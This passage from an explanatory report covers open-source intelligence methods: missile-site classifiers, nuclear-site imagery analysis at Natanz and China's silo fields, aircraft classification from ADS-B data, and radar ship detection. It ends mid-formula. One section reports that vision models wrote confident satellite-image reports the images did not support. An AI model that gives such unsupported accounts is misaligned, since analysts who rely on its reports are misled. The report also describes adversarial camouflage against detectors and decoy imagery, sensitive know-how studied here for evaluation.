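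Nobody using the classifier could have found all 16 sites. It detected the missing site with 99.999% confidence, but in only one square, and the grouping program discarded isolated detections as probable errors.

However, the classifier found sites missing from the public list. All three students had spotted two of these, and five of the six people using the classifier accepted both. One had its pads in a half-circle, unlike any other Chinese site in the collection, so the network had learned something more general than the layouts in its examples.

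### What the search cost

The 42 minutes include only human time. SpaceNews wrongly reported that the computer had searched the area in less than an hour. The scan took about 13 hours on four graphics processors, and preparing the images took up to eight hours for each of ten blocks. From start to finish, a first search might well have taken longer than a student's 60 hours, although nobody had to watch it.

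In the cost model, the $30-an-hour analyst from the harbour example would cost about $1,716 for the unaided search and $21 for the assisted one. Computing adds perhaps $150 to the assisted search. Marcum and colleagues do not report how long it took to check the training examples, but checking the 94 sites at five minutes each would add $235. On these assumptions, the first assisted search costs about $406, a quarter as much as the unaided search. A second search in similar terrain would need no new examples and would cost about a tenth as much as the unaided search. These figures exclude the images, which the team got free through a foundation that DigitalGlobe set up. The team wrote that the study would not have been possible without this access.

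For an area this size, the software was a convenience by the rough test used earlier, because three students found most of the sites by hand in a week or two. It would be more than a convenience for a search of all of China, which is about 108 times larger. Searching the country by eye would take one person around 6,200 hours, or three years of full-time work, while rejecting the software's false candidates at the same rate would take about 76 hours. The software would save time again whenever someone repeated the search with newer images.

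There is no documented harm from the study. Most of the sites were already on a public list, and foreign air forces presumably knew about them. Davis told SpaceNews that American agencies have too few people to examine all the images they collect, and he saw the method as a way to help. The university also put up a demonstration website where anyone could search for Chinese missile sites.

### Looking for the parts of a site

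Three years later, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues searched the same area again, aiming to reduce the false alarms (*Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, 2020). They worried that too many false alarms would tire analysts and make them stop trusting the software. They calculated that a detector with 99% accuracy on test images could make 88,000 errors in 10,000 square kilometres.

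A newer network, trained on 101 sites, cut the list from 2,079 candidates to 354 and kept all 16 real sites. The team then trained separate classifiers to recognise a site's parts: launch pads, missiles, launcher vehicles and groups of vehicles. They ran these only on the 354 candidates, using sharper images, and a small neural network combined the results. The best version that kept every real site left 55 candidates, reducing the false ones by 88%, from 338 to 39. A stricter version left 26 candidates but lost one real site.

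The combined parts test would not have worked as a first search. It wrongly accepted 39 of 338 false candidates (11.5%), a rate that would have produced about 156,000 false alarms over the whole area. But the first network had already raised the base rate of real sites from one in 85,000 to one in 22, so 29% of the candidates the test accepted were real. Le Monde's reporters also raised their base rate by looking for bodyguards on a quiet road near the president's house.

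The 88% is probably somewhat flattering. Cannaday and colleagues tried more than 200 combinations of detectors and methods on the same 16 sites and reported the best ones. They did set their thresholds on sites elsewhere in China, which limits the problem. They did not time anyone using the shorter list, but the earlier figures show roughly when it would matter:

| Time per check | 2,079 candidates | 354 candidates | 55 candidates |
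|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 42 minutes | 7 minutes | 1 minute |
| 1 minute | 35 hours | 6 hours | 55 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 347 hours | 59 hours | 9 hours |

If each candidate can be checked at a glance, the work on parts saves six minutes. If each takes ten minutes to check, the search is no faster than looking by eye without that work, and takes about a day with it.

### Thirty examples, or a single click

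The Missouri team needed a list of known sites, specialist skills and a server running for most of a day before they could search for one kind of object. Researchers have since trained general-purpose models on millions of satellite and aerial images, and users can use these to find things for which nobody has trained a dedicated classifier.

*On-the-Fly OVD Adaptation with FLAME* (Refael, Aides and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, from Google. It starts with a model that looks for objects described in words, but that model has trouble telling a "fishing boat" from a "yacht". The system therefore picks out the borderline cases, asks the user to label up to 30 of them as right or wrong, and trains a small classifier on the answers. The training takes about a minute on an ordinary processor.

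Refael and colleagues tested this on two standard collections of aerial images, using average precision, which summarises precision at every level of recall and would be 100% for a perfect detector. The 30 examples raised the score from 32% to 54% on one collection and from 29% to 53% on the other. The method still depends on labelling, because the underlying model had learned from three million images and a further 67,000 that people had annotated, but the user doesn't have to do any of that work.

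The averages combine very uneven results. The score for motorway toll stations rose from 0 to 99%, while the score for tennis courts in one collection fell from 77% to 1%. The method failed for airports and train stations because the search by words returned nothing for the user to label. The same could happen in a search for an unusual military object. The objects in these collections are also common, so the scores don't show how many false alarms a search for 16 sites in 1.35 million squares would produce.

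Full training still helps a great deal. *Generalized Small Object Detection* (2026) presents a detector that a user directs by pointing at an object. It scored about 54% on one of the same collections without training on it, and 85% after training on its labelled images.

*Lens* (Akbari Asanjan, Upadhyaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that needs even less from the user. The user clicks on one example, and the program highlights everything in the area that looks like it. The program first turns each patch of ground into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that patches with similar contents get similar lists. A search then only has to compare lists. Preparing 1.31 million patches, almost as many as there are separate squares in the Missouri area, took 169 seconds on a single processor thread, and each search of all of them took under half a second.

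The speed comes partly from coarser images. The program used free pictures from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, in which a pixel covers ten metres, so a missile launcher would fill about one pixel. Akbari Asanjan and colleagues tested how well it identified types of land cover, and its F1 score averaged 39%, ranging from 9% for wetlands to 80% for water. Even for water, its average precision and recall imply that it wrongly labelled nearly 7% of everything else as water. At that rate it would produce about 91,000 false candidates in the Missouri area.

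A single click is therefore a poor way to find something rare. Akbari Asanjan and colleagues suggest using it to collect training examples, since a person can correct the results in minutes. That gives a first hundred labels, close to the 94 the Missouri team had, without a week's work.

Other groups now do this preparation for everyone. According to *Earth Embeddings* (2026), the field is moving from models that users must train to embeddings they can download. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (2025) describes one such set, designed for mapping tasks with few labels. *EarthEmbeddingExplorer* (2026) is a web page where anyone can search 248,719 satellite patches from around the world by typing a description or supplying a picture, without special hardware. In the cost model, the provider does the first look once, and every later searcher can reuse it almost for free.

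### Language models as analysts

LLM agents can now do some of the work that the Missouri novices did. In *Earth AI* (2025), Bell, Aides and colleagues describe a Google agent that takes a question in plain language, chooses which image models and databases to use, and combines the results. They intend it for people who can't program but can judge whether an answer makes sense.

*VICoT-Agent* (2025) gives an example closer to intelligence work. The agent starts with a satellite image of a docked aircraft carrier whose hull number is too blurred to read. It calls a detection program, which labels the ship "military warship cargo ship" with less than 40% confidence. The agent then crops and sharpens the image until it can read the number. This example doesn't show how often the agent succeeds.

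In *RSure-Agent* (2026), a second model checks each finding from an image tool and accepts it, rejects it or asks for more evidence. Its instructions are to require stronger evidence from tools with a poor record. A checker like this could go through a list of 2,079 candidates without fatigue, and could also do some of the slower checks that made false alarms so time-consuming in the table above.

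It is less clear how far anyone can rely on such a checker. *SenseBench* (2026) tested 29 models on satellite images with faults such as noise or blur, and they often wrote confident reports that the image did not support. The models did much worse when an image had several faults at once. A plausible but false report also takes a person longer to reject than a mistaken detection. *VisualNeedle* (2026) tested models on 300 searches for small details in images, though not specifically satellite images. The best model was right 56% of the time, and the majority answer of human testers was right 63% of the time. Those results are from May, and newer models have come out since.

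### New terrain, camouflage and decoys

Later work supports Marcum and colleagues' advice to train separately for each region more than it supports the comparison behind that advice. *BELDE* (2026) tested many kinds of model on land-cover maps and found that all of them lost accuracy in regions they had not seen, and that larger models did not solve the problem. It is also hard to predict how much a few local examples will help. The *Few-Shot Adaptation Benchmark for Remote Sensing Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models with similar scores before such training could differ widely after it, and that no training method was best throughout. Someone searching a new country would need a set of known sites there to test whether the software works, and for a rare object that set may not exist.

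The Missouri sites were also fixed, and nobody had designed them to fool a classifier. Davis told SpaceNews that mobile launchers, such as North Korea's, are harder to find because a crew can keep one in a cave until it is time to fire. A better classifier would not help, because a launcher in a cave does not appear in the satellite image.

Vehicles in the open can also be made harder to detect. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) studies how changes that someone could realistically make to a vehicle's surface and shape affect software that detects vehicles in overhead images. It names military camouflage as a possible use.

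Decoys would make the checking slower. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) recounts that armies have long built mock airbases and dummy tanks, and they might conceivably also try to slip artificial satellite images into an opponent's supply. A ring of empty concrete pads would pass the Missouri classifier, and with a few dummy launchers it might pass the 2020 parts test as well. It would also pass a person's one-second look, because it would look exactly as the briefing had described. Each novice took about 42 minutes to reject the 2,064 accidental false alarms. If each good decoy took an hour to compare with other images and reports, fifty would take 50 hours, nearly as long as searching the whole area by eye.

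## Open-source investigations of nuclear sites

The Missouri searchers already knew what a missile site looks like, but people who study nuclear programmes from outside government often have to work out what a building is for, with few examples to compare it with. Most of them work at universities and think tanks, and they combine satellite images with official statements, television footage and trade records. Two of their best-known finds, at an Iranian enrichment site in 2020 and in the deserts of western China in 2021, involved almost no machine learning.

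### The "industrial shed" at Natanz

Natanz is Iran's main site for enriching uranium. Its centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to raise the share of the isotope used in reactors and bombs. A fire broke out there early on 2 July 2020. Iran's atomic energy organization called it an "incident" at an "industrial shed" under construction and released a photograph. Gambrell (2020), in *AP report*, described a two-storey brick building with scorch marks, a roof apparently destroyed by the fire and a door that looked blown off its hinges.

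By the end of the day two research groups had worked out what the building was. A US satellite that tracks fires had detected one at about 2 a.m. in the north-west corner of the compound. According to VOA's *Setback for Iran's Nuclear Program After Mystery Fire at Centrifuge Assembly Site* (2020), the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington matched the building in Iran's photograph to one on Google Earth. The Institute had identified that building from satellite pictures in 2017 as a workshop for assembling centrifuges.

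Fabian Hinz, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, reached the same conclusion from satellite images and a state television programme. A television crew had toured the workshop just before it opened in June 2018, and someone had posted the video on YouTube. The video showed rooms of what looked like new machinery in a building officially named the Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center.

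Iran itself had published the most useful evidence. It presumably released the photograph to support its account of a minor fire, and the television tour advertised a modern factory. Sarah Burkhard, a researcher at the Institute, told VOA that the tour showed Iran was proud of the site. Neither item revealed much alone, but together with a satellite image they showed that Iran had lost a workshop full of precision equipment that export controls would make hard to replace. Burkhard said the Institute knew of no other such workshop in Iran.

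Hinz and the Institute relied on overlapping evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two fully independent findings would be. Three days later, on 5 July, the Iranian spokesman who had played down the fire confirmed that it had badly damaged the centrifuge assembly centre and said it could slow the development of advanced centrifuges (DW's *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility damaged in fire*, 2020).

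The cause was much harder to establish. Brumfiel (2020) reported in *Satellite Images Reveal Damage At Iranian Nuclear Facility* that images from two satellite companies showed debris hundreds of feet from the building, and that Hinz thought an explosion inside it was very likely. On 8 July, Albright, Burkhard and Pabian (2020) described a single large detonation that had possibly left a crater, and suggested in *Damage to the Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center (ICAC) at Natanz* that it might well have involved an explosive device.

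*Update on Assessing the Detonation at the Natanz Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center* (2020) revised this the next day. Pairing a new image with earlier ones taken from other angles gave a three-dimensional view of the ruins, in which the "crater" looked more like a pile of rubble. The update also noted a feature below ground level that could be a gas pipe. That left three possibilities: an accident, a planted bomb, or a cyberattack that caused a leak. An Iranian outlet with ties to the country's security council had meanwhile called the explosion a deliberate attack, according to the Arms Control Association. The images could help show where the explosion began, but not who was responsible.

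### Reading a reactor from above

The Natanz analysts had a photograph from the ground and a television tour, but analysts often have little besides satellite images. *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age* (Krawec, 2025) explains how to interpret them. Krawec wrote it for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank that Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945. Her example is the CFR-600, a pair of Chinese fast breeder reactors. Fast breeders make more plutonium than they consume, so outsiders want to know whether the reactors are running and might supply plutonium for weapons.

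Krawec's method has four steps: learn the context, get the images, analyse them and draw conclusions. The first takes most of the skill. Before looking closely at a picture, the analyst works out what this type of reactor should look like. The CFR-600 is cooled with liquid sodium instead of water, so there should be no open cooling ponds. Sodium reacts violently with air and water, so the plant has to keep it covered with argon gas. The reactor building should be 40 to 50 metres long, probably with a domed roof, and stand near the middle of the site.

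She then looked for these features in images with half-metre pixels. A dome is hard to recognise from directly overhead, but it casts a curved shadow, which she found on the ground to the north. Four tall, thin cylinders with metal caps could be the argon towers. A large building joined to the reactor by a corridor is likely to be the turbine hall, and two sports fields suggest housing for staff. An image from September 2022, taken before the builders had put the roof on, shows the outline of the reactor vessel. It is better evidence than anything visible today, and it is available only because a satellite happened to photograph the site then.

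Krawec also warns that a lack of steam at the CFR-600 does not show that the plant is shut down, because the gases that leave the stack do not usually form a visible cloud. Someone with a good general knowledge of power stations could easily make this mistake. She relied instead on an image from May 2025 that shows water flowing from the plant back into the sea, and concluded that at least one reactor was operating. The water alone would be weak evidence, since pumps can also run during tests, but she also cites a December 2023 article on the first unit's start-up.

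She advises analysts to label each finding "possible", "probable" or "likely", and to save money by "tipping and cueing", which means watching for signs of construction in free Sentinel-2 images and buying a sharp commercial image only when something has changed. Sentinel-2 covers each place every five days. In the cost model, this method reduces the cost of collecting data.

### The silo fields in China

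A silo is an underground tube that protects a missile until launch. In early 2021, outsiders knew of about 20 Chinese silos in service for intercontinental missiles. The search that changed this began with a short video of a military exercise on Chinese state television. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) compared the scenery with satellite images and located a training area of 1,000 square kilometres near Jilantai, in Inner Mongolia, according to *Eyes in the Sky* by his colleague Korda (2026). The Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, was building silos there. Kristensen published the find in September 2019, and the Pentagon credited it in its 2020 report on the Chinese military, according to *China's Expanding Missile Training Area* by FAS.

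The builders at Jilantai covered each silo with a temporary shelter. The first four shelters were solid, like large garages. In early 2021 the builders put inflatable domes, like those that cover tennis courts in winter, over ten more possible silos. The domes kept out sandstorms, stopped concrete from freezing at 25 degrees below zero, and hid the work from satellites.

In June 2021 Decker Eveleth, whom Core Memory describes as an undergraduate at Reed College, found the same shelters near Yumen, about 120 of them. He worked with Jeffrey Lewis, the arms control expert who had worried about Strava in 2018. Lewis and Eveleth (2021), in *Chinese ICBM Silos*, set out why they thought the shelters covered silos:

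- They matched the shelters at Jilantai, where parts of a silo had been visible outside.
- Some earlier images showed a round hole in the ground before the shelter went up.
- They stood about three kilometres apart across some 1,800 square kilometres, a pattern like one the United States once planned for its own missiles.
- Trenches, presumably for communication cables, connected groups of ten to what might be launch control centres.

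They had first told people that construction began after February 2021. They later found from older images that it had started in March 2020, and they said so in the article.

Once analysts knew what to look for, they quickly found other fields. In late July FAS announced a second field, near Hami, where Korda had found signs of 110 silos. In mid-August a research unit at the US Air Force's Air University disclosed a third, near Ordos. Korda now puts the total for the three fields at 320 silos.

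The finds depended on Planet's satellite images, which had pixels three metres wide and covered the area almost daily. Lewis and Eveleth used these because a sharper image at the time covered only about 78 square kilometres, so photographing all of China once would have taken more than 120,000 of them. Korda writes that the best affordable images in 2010 had pixels close to a metre wide, while several companies now offer pixels of 25 centimetres or less, small enough to show people. He says other companies can photograph the whole globe every day at 50 centimetres.

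The table shows how many pixels would cover one dome, which FAS estimates at 4,125 square metres, and a silo lid six metres across.

| Images | Pixel width | How often | Pixels on a dome | Pixels on a silo lid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, free | 10 m | every 5 days | 41 | less than 1 |
| Planet, 2021 | 3 m | almost daily | about 460 | 3 |
| Large fleets, 2026 | 0.5 m | daily | 16,500 | about 110 |
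| Sharpest commercial, 2026 | 0.25 m | varies | 66,000 | about 450 |

China covered each silo with a dome that hid its details but made its location much easier to find. In Planet's images, the dome was an obvious white rectangle, while a finished silo would have been only three pixels. Someone who knew where to look could probably have seen the silo fields even in the free images.

### Checking the silos

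Chinese officials neither confirmed nor denied the finds. The foreign ministry said it was "not aware" of the situation at Hami (Bugos and Masterson, 2021, *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*). The state-run Global Times reported that some people in China thought the sites might be foundations for wind turbines. Its editor, Hu Xijin, accused Lewis of having "blurted the nonsense out" without knowing the basic features of the missile he was writing about (South China Morning Post, *Is China building a vast network of nuclear missile silos?*).

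A wind farm was a reasonable alternative explanation, since turbines also stand in regular rows in deserts. *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* (FAS, 2021) checked this by examining a site elsewhere in China with a roughly similar pattern. Sharper images of that site showed much smaller structures of a different kind, for windmills. Better evidence came when the builders removed the shelters, more than 40 of them by late 2021, including at least 29 at Yumen. This revealed what looked like silo hatches on raised mounds, with wide-turning roads for long trucks, as at Jilantai. The analysts had made their claim in the summer, so the autumn images were in effect a test of it.

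FAS still wrote "suspected" and "apparent" throughout, and warned against confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only what fits one's theory. US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, was less cautious. After the second find, it tweeted that the public had discovered "what we have been saying all along" (Newser's *Satellites Spot New Silo Field for Nuclear Missiles in China*). The Pentagon did not publish the locations and layout of the fields until December 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025).

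China took about five years to comment publicly on its nuclear missile silos. In July 2026, the Russian state broadcaster RT (2026) reported that China had admitted expanding its infrastructure for nuclear missiles. In September, *Nakon godina nagađanja Kina prvi put priznala što drži u silosima* (2026), in the Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list, described public remarks about the silos by a source directly linked to the Chinese state and called them the first since 2021. Meanwhile, Torode, Chen and Kawoosa (2026), in *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos*, used satellite images to report a large network of new military sites nearby.

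### Empty silos and other errors

The images did not show how many of the silos would hold missiles. In the late 1970s the United States planned to shuffle 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters, so that the Soviet Union could never be sure of destroying them all. China studied the idea in the 1980s but chose instead to build decoy silos, shallow holes that looked like real ones. Lewis leaned strongly towards seeing the new fields as a similar shell game, while Eveleth was neutral. Kristensen and Korda (2021) thought it possible but asked why China would need several fields when one large one should be enough.

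The Pentagon now believes that China has probably loaded more than 100 of the silos (Ali, 2025, *China likely loaded more than 100 ICBMs in silo fields*), about a third of the total. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about 600 warheads, up from 350 in a 2021 estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. That increase is far smaller than one would have predicted in 2021 by assuming that each silo would soon hold a missile with several warheads.

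An earlier estimate had gone badly wrong in this way. In 2011 Phillip Karber, a Georgetown University professor whose students had studied China's military tunnels, suggested that the country might have as many as 3,000 warheads. But the number of warheads a country could hide in its tunnels is a poor guide to how many it has. Lewis criticised the report at the time, and *Counting China's bombs*, a collection of posts from Arms Control Wonk, the blog he writes for, refers to the "3,000-warhead myth". In 2020 the Pentagon estimated that the stockpile was in the low 200s.

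In 2011 a complex in north-eastern Syria also came under suspicion because its layout resembled an enrichment plant that the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had designed for Libya. The complex turned out to be a textile factory.

A building's resemblance to a known enrichment plant can be very misleading because such plants are rare. Suppose one large industrial building in 10,000 is a secret enrichment plant, and that 90% of such plants and 1% of ordinary factories match a known design. By the formula for precision given earlier, a building that matches has less than a 1% chance of being an enrichment plant. A second, independent sign that is equally strong, such as unusual security, raises the chance to 45%, and a third raises it to 99%.

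The numbers are invented, and the calculation works only if the signs are independent. A large hall and a large car park count as little more than one sign, since any big employer has both. The silo analysts had several clues that a wind farm would be unlikely to share, and some, like the round holes, were largely independent of the others. The Syrian complex had a floor plan that looked right for a nuclear site, but cotton spinning also needs large halls.

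Estimates of this kind can also be very accurate. In 2010 Kristensen and his colleague Robert Norris calculated that the United States had 5,100 nuclear warheads. As they were about to publish, the government declassified the real number, 5,113. Few countries document their weapons as fully as the United States, though, and China has never released a figure that could be used to check estimates of its stockpile.

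### What machine learning contributed

In the silo case, machine learning could have automated only the initial search of the images, which Eveleth did by eye. A classifier would have had little training data in June 2021, because analysts knew of only 14 finished or suspected silos at Jilantai, and the domes there were a few months old. The Missouri team, by comparison, trained on 94 sites. By the rough test from the opening section, software would have been a convenience, because a student with access to the images found the field without it.

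Machine learning might have helped more after the domes were discovered. FAS reported late in 2021 that nobody had spotted other dome complexes on this scale in China, but people searching by eye cannot say how likely they are to have missed one. A program that had found, say, 19 of every 20 known domes could search the entire country, and finding no others would then be useful evidence that there were none. Later search tools that work from a single clicked example would suit the job well because the domes are large and nearly identical.

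People have also used software to watch sites they already knew about. Janes (2021), the defence intelligence company, studied the new underground works south of Natanz by combining very frequent satellite pictures with software that automatically identified objects on the ground. Its analysts also followed the growth of roads and piles of excavated earth. They concluded that construction had moved fast after the 2020 explosion and slowed by March 2021. A program can easily do the tedious work of counting the same things in hundreds of pictures, but it was the analysts who judged that the slowdown might mean the digging was nearly over.

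Korda describes a newer use of machine learning with radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud. The satellite flies the same path twice and records the echo from each patch of ground both times. The two echoes match almost exactly if nothing has moved, but a truck that presses down the gravel changes the echo, even if the road looks the same in photographs from both dates. This technique, called coherent change detection, is old, but Korda credits sharper commercial radar images and AI-based detection software with making it far more detailed. Someone who can tell construction traffic from the movement of a missile launcher still has to interpret the result.

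Trade records are better suited to a classifier because there are too many to review quickly by hand. A country that builds centrifuges in secret has to buy pumps, special metals and electronics that also have ordinary uses, and customs data may record the seller, the buyer and the goods. In 2021 C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear dangers, used machine learning to rank such records by how likely they were to involve illicit nuclear procurement.

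The base rate matters even more here than with missile sites. If 100 shipments in a million were illicit, a classifier that caught 90 of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce about 10,000 suspects. Checking them at ten minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours, and a customs record is harder to judge at a glance than a ring of launch pads. Most of the flagged companies would be innocent, so a ranking is useful for deciding which records to read first but is not good grounds for refusing a company a loan. Because such a classifier learns from smugglers who have already been caught, it may also miss those who work differently.

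Machine learning gives more modest help to analysts who work with images. Krawec lists the usual difficulties they face with a remedy for each, and the only remedy that uses machine learning is machine translation, for documents and signs in languages the analyst can't read. Skilled analysts remain scarce, and it can take years to become competent, according to *Training the next generation of nuclear analysts* from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), partly because analysts have to tell nuclear storage sites from ordinary ones and recognise particular vehicles from space. FAS has run a training camp since 2025, and Korda says the second one drew more than 250 applications from around the world.

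### For and against publishing

Korda argues that independent estimates let diplomats discuss nuclear forces with foreign counterparts without giving away secrets, and that they open up debate in countries such as China, where the state says little. The silo fields are a good example. Kristensen and Korda point out that US officials had claimed for years that China would at least double its stockpile, but gave the public no details to support this. After the summer of 2021, anyone could look at the evidence. Political scientists noted in Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* that the images came from private companies and that the analysts needed no security clearance.

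The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, cannot monitor everything, and it expects the world's nuclear power capacity to grow 2.5-fold. In *Too much information, too little IAEA*, Fischer (2026) argues that outside analysts can fill some of the gaps in treaty verification, provided their work feeds into inspections and does not replace them.

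The history of Natanz supports him on both points. The site became a public issue in 2002, when satellite photographs showed Iran building an underground facility there, and IAEA inspectors visited the following year. Outsiders knew from the photographs where to look, but they needed a visit to learn what was inside. Verifying a treaty on warheads would also require visits, because warheads are small enough to keep indoors. Korda suggests that radar change detection could in theory help to verify future agreements, presumably those covering things that leave tracks, such as mobile launchers.

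Zegart, who opened her 2023 presentation with the Natanz fire, lists four risks alongside the benefits. Mistakes can spread widely and waste officials' time, governments may plant false evidence, they may hide things better once they learn what gave them away, and crises become harder to manage when everyone is watching. After an explosion destroyed its centrifuge workshop, Iran decided in the summer of 2020 to rebuild it under a mountain, as Albright, Burkhard and Pabian (2020) reported in *Looking for Evidence of the Construction of Iran's New Centrifuge Assembly Plant*. The explosion is enough to explain that decision, whether or not analysts' work influenced it.

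Publishing could also help someone attack a site. Lewis and Eveleth themselves wrote that silos are extremely easy to identify by satellite and vulnerable to accurate missiles. This probably matters little for the Chinese fields, because a country able to destroy hundreds of silos has its own spy satellites, and Strategic Command implied that it already knew about the fields.

An ordinary building such as the Natanz workshop is a harder case because a small group could damage it, and such a group would gain most from a free report identifying which building to target. The Institute had publicly identified the workshop three years before the explosion. An unknown group calling itself the Cheetahs of the Homeland claimed responsibility in an email to the BBC, though the Associated Press could not verify the claim. Nothing suggests that whoever caused the explosion, if anyone did, relied on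 the Institute's work, and Iranian television had also shown the building.

The political effects are easier to document. Bugos and Masterson report that Republicans in Congress cited the silo fields as a reason to modernise American nuclear weapons faster. Hu Xijin said that American institutions were hyping the story to put pressure on China, and called for a stronger Chinese deterrent (Macau Daily Times). FAS had urged the Biden administration not to overreact and feared that the news would encourage worst-case planning in other nuclear states. Withholding the findings would not obviously have been safer, because the Pentagon would have planned with the same information and the public would have had to rely on the Pentagon's account.

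## Spotting surveillance aircraft and untracked ships from movement records

Analysts recognise silos and missile sites by their shape, but they can sometimes tell what an aircraft or ship is doing from the way it moves. Most public records of these movements come from safety systems. To help avoid collisions, aircraft broadcast their identity and position by a radio signal called ADS-B, and ships use one called AIS. Anyone with a suitable antenna can receive both signals, and websites such as Flightradar24 combine readings from many antennas into traffic maps.

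### A program trained on known spy planes

The FBI registers its surveillance planes to fictitious companies, but reporters had already identified many of them. BuzzFeed News (2016) analysed flights that almost 100 FBI and Department of Homeland Security (DHS) planes made between August and December 2015. In 2017 its reporters used these planes as training examples to look for others, a method they described in CJR's *How BuzzFeed News revealed hidden spy planes in US airspace* (2017).

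Flightradar24's data gave each plane's position, altitude, speed and compass bearing, usually several times a minute for the surveillance planes. From four months of these records the reporters calculated a set of features for almost 20,000 aircraft:

- how fast each plane turned
- its speed and altitude
- how long its flights lasted, and the area of a rectangle drawn around each flight path
- its manufacturer and model
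- its squawk codes, the four-digit numbers that a plane's transponder sends to air traffic control

A plane whose bearing changes from 10 to 100 degrees in 30 seconds is turning at three degrees a second. An airliner might turn that fast a few times in a flight, but a plane watching a house does so for hours. The size of the rectangle that encloses the flight path also helps tell them apart, because three hours of circling covers a much smaller area than a three-hour airline flight.

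The reporters used the features to train a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. Each tree puts an aircraft through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether it usually turns faster than one degree a second and then whether it flies slower than 150 knots. Training picks the tests that best separate the labelled examples. A single tree tends to pick up accidental quirks of its examples, so a random forest trains many trees, each on a random part of the data, and counts their votes. If 450 of 500 trees classify a plane as surveillance, it scores 90%.

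The model was trained on the known spy planes and 500 aircraft chosen at random. If one aircraft in 200 was an undiscovered spy plane, two or three of the 500 would have been mislabeled, which probably did little harm. The turning rate was the most useful feature.

The top 20 candidates included planes belonging to the cities of Mesa and Phoenix, two Californian sheriffs and the Ohio State Highway Patrol. Other planes were part of more secret operations. The US Marshals had flown a plane over Mexico to hunt drug cartel leaders, and a military contractor that tracks terrorists in Africa was also flying over American cities. One plane belonged to a company that seems to be a front for a Florida sheriff's office, and another to a front for US Customs and Border Protection.

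A person could have done the first screening by hand. Spending 30 seconds on each of 20,000 maps, each showing one plane's flights over four months, would take about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work. The classifier was therefore a convenience, although few editors would pay a reporter for a month of screening on a hunch.

### Skydivers, porpoises and a powered parachute

The program also flagged several skydiving operations, whose planes circle over one small area as they climb and so resemble surveillance planes. With so many aircraft, a false alarm rate of 1% would have produced about 200 wrongly flagged planes. Checking each one took far longer than the second the Missouri novices needed to dismiss a picture of an empty field. The reporters had to look up registrations, obtain documents from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and ask the owners, who often didn't want to talk.

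Some of the answers were misleading. One contractor's chief executive said his plane was watching harbour porpoises near San Francisco. The marine centre he was working with told the reporters the dates did not match, and most of the circling was over land. US Special Operations Command later confirmed the flights had supported naval training. Another company said its circling plane only tested wireless equipment and collected no data on anyone. The reporters could not check this from the flight path, because a plane testing surveillance equipment flies the same circles as one using it.

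The strangest candidates were two U-28A spy planes flown by Air Force special operations. One was transmitting a code that identified it as a powered parachute, and the other appeared to be a photographer's small drone. Some U-28As were still using codes from their old civilian registrations, which the authorities had since reissued to other owners. Their paths over the Florida Panhandle and their registration history revealed what they were. The false identities did not hide the planes from the classifier, because it relied mainly on how they flew.

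Later work suggests that the method works on more than one set of planes. In *Classi-Fly*, Strohmeier, Smith and colleagues (2020) used several hundred thousand publicly collected flights to infer aircraft categories and were right more than 88% of the time. They also found it feasible to detect police and surveillance aircraft automatically.

### Hiding an aircraft's identity

Governments have tried to protect such planes by controlling the data. In 2014 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) asked the FAA to remove 95 DEA aircraft from the feed it supplies to commercial tracking websites. A few still appeared, and BuzzFeed's classifier flagged two of them. Other DEA aircraft showed up on ADS-B Exchange, where enthusiasts pool signals from their own antennas and ignore the FAA's list. The FAA can't filter these radio signals, which anyone underneath the plane can pick up.

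The FAA also runs a privacy scheme that lends owners temporary transponder codes, which the public registry does not link to them. This hides a plane from someone who looks it up by its code, but gives much less protection against someone who tracks its movements, because an aircraft that keeps returning to the same hangar soon becomes recognisable under its new code. The scheme would not have hidden any of BuzzFeed's planes from the random forest, which did not rely on ownership records. A surveillance plane could avoid that kind of detection only by flying differently, but surveillance usually requires circling.

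### Matching radar images with ships' broadcasts

The planes BuzzFeed identified were all broadcasting their positions. Many ships don't, so finding them takes a second source of data. Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit that monitors fishing, used radar satellites. The resulting study, *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024), covered the years 2017 to 2021 and the coastal waters that hold more than 75% of the world's industrial activity at sea.

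The radar images came from the European Sentinel-1 satellites, which return to most coasts about every six days. A metal ship reflects radar strongly, so it shows up as a bright spot on a darker sea. The program counted a pixel as a possible ship if it passed this test:

*brightness > average of the surrounding sea + n × standard deviation of the surrounding sea*

The standard deviation measures how much the brightness of the sea varies, and *n* was between 14 and 24, depending on the satellite and the year. The test compares each pixel with its surroundings, as Strava's heatmap does, so it works in both calm and rough water. A neural network then estimated each object's length and removed false detections. Other filters dealt with problems such as cars on coastal motorways, which can appear in the sea more than a kilometre from the road because radar misplaces moving objects. About 23.1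 million ship detections remained.

The next step was to find out which of these ships had been broadcasting. An image rarely coincides with an AIS message, so Paolo and colleagues had to estimate where each broadcasting ship was when the satellite passed. They used a year of AIS data to map where a ship of a given type and speed is likely to be some minutes before or after a message. They then scored each possible pairing of a ship with a bright spot:

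*score = likelihood that the ship was at that spot × chance that radar would detect it × agreement between the two lengths*

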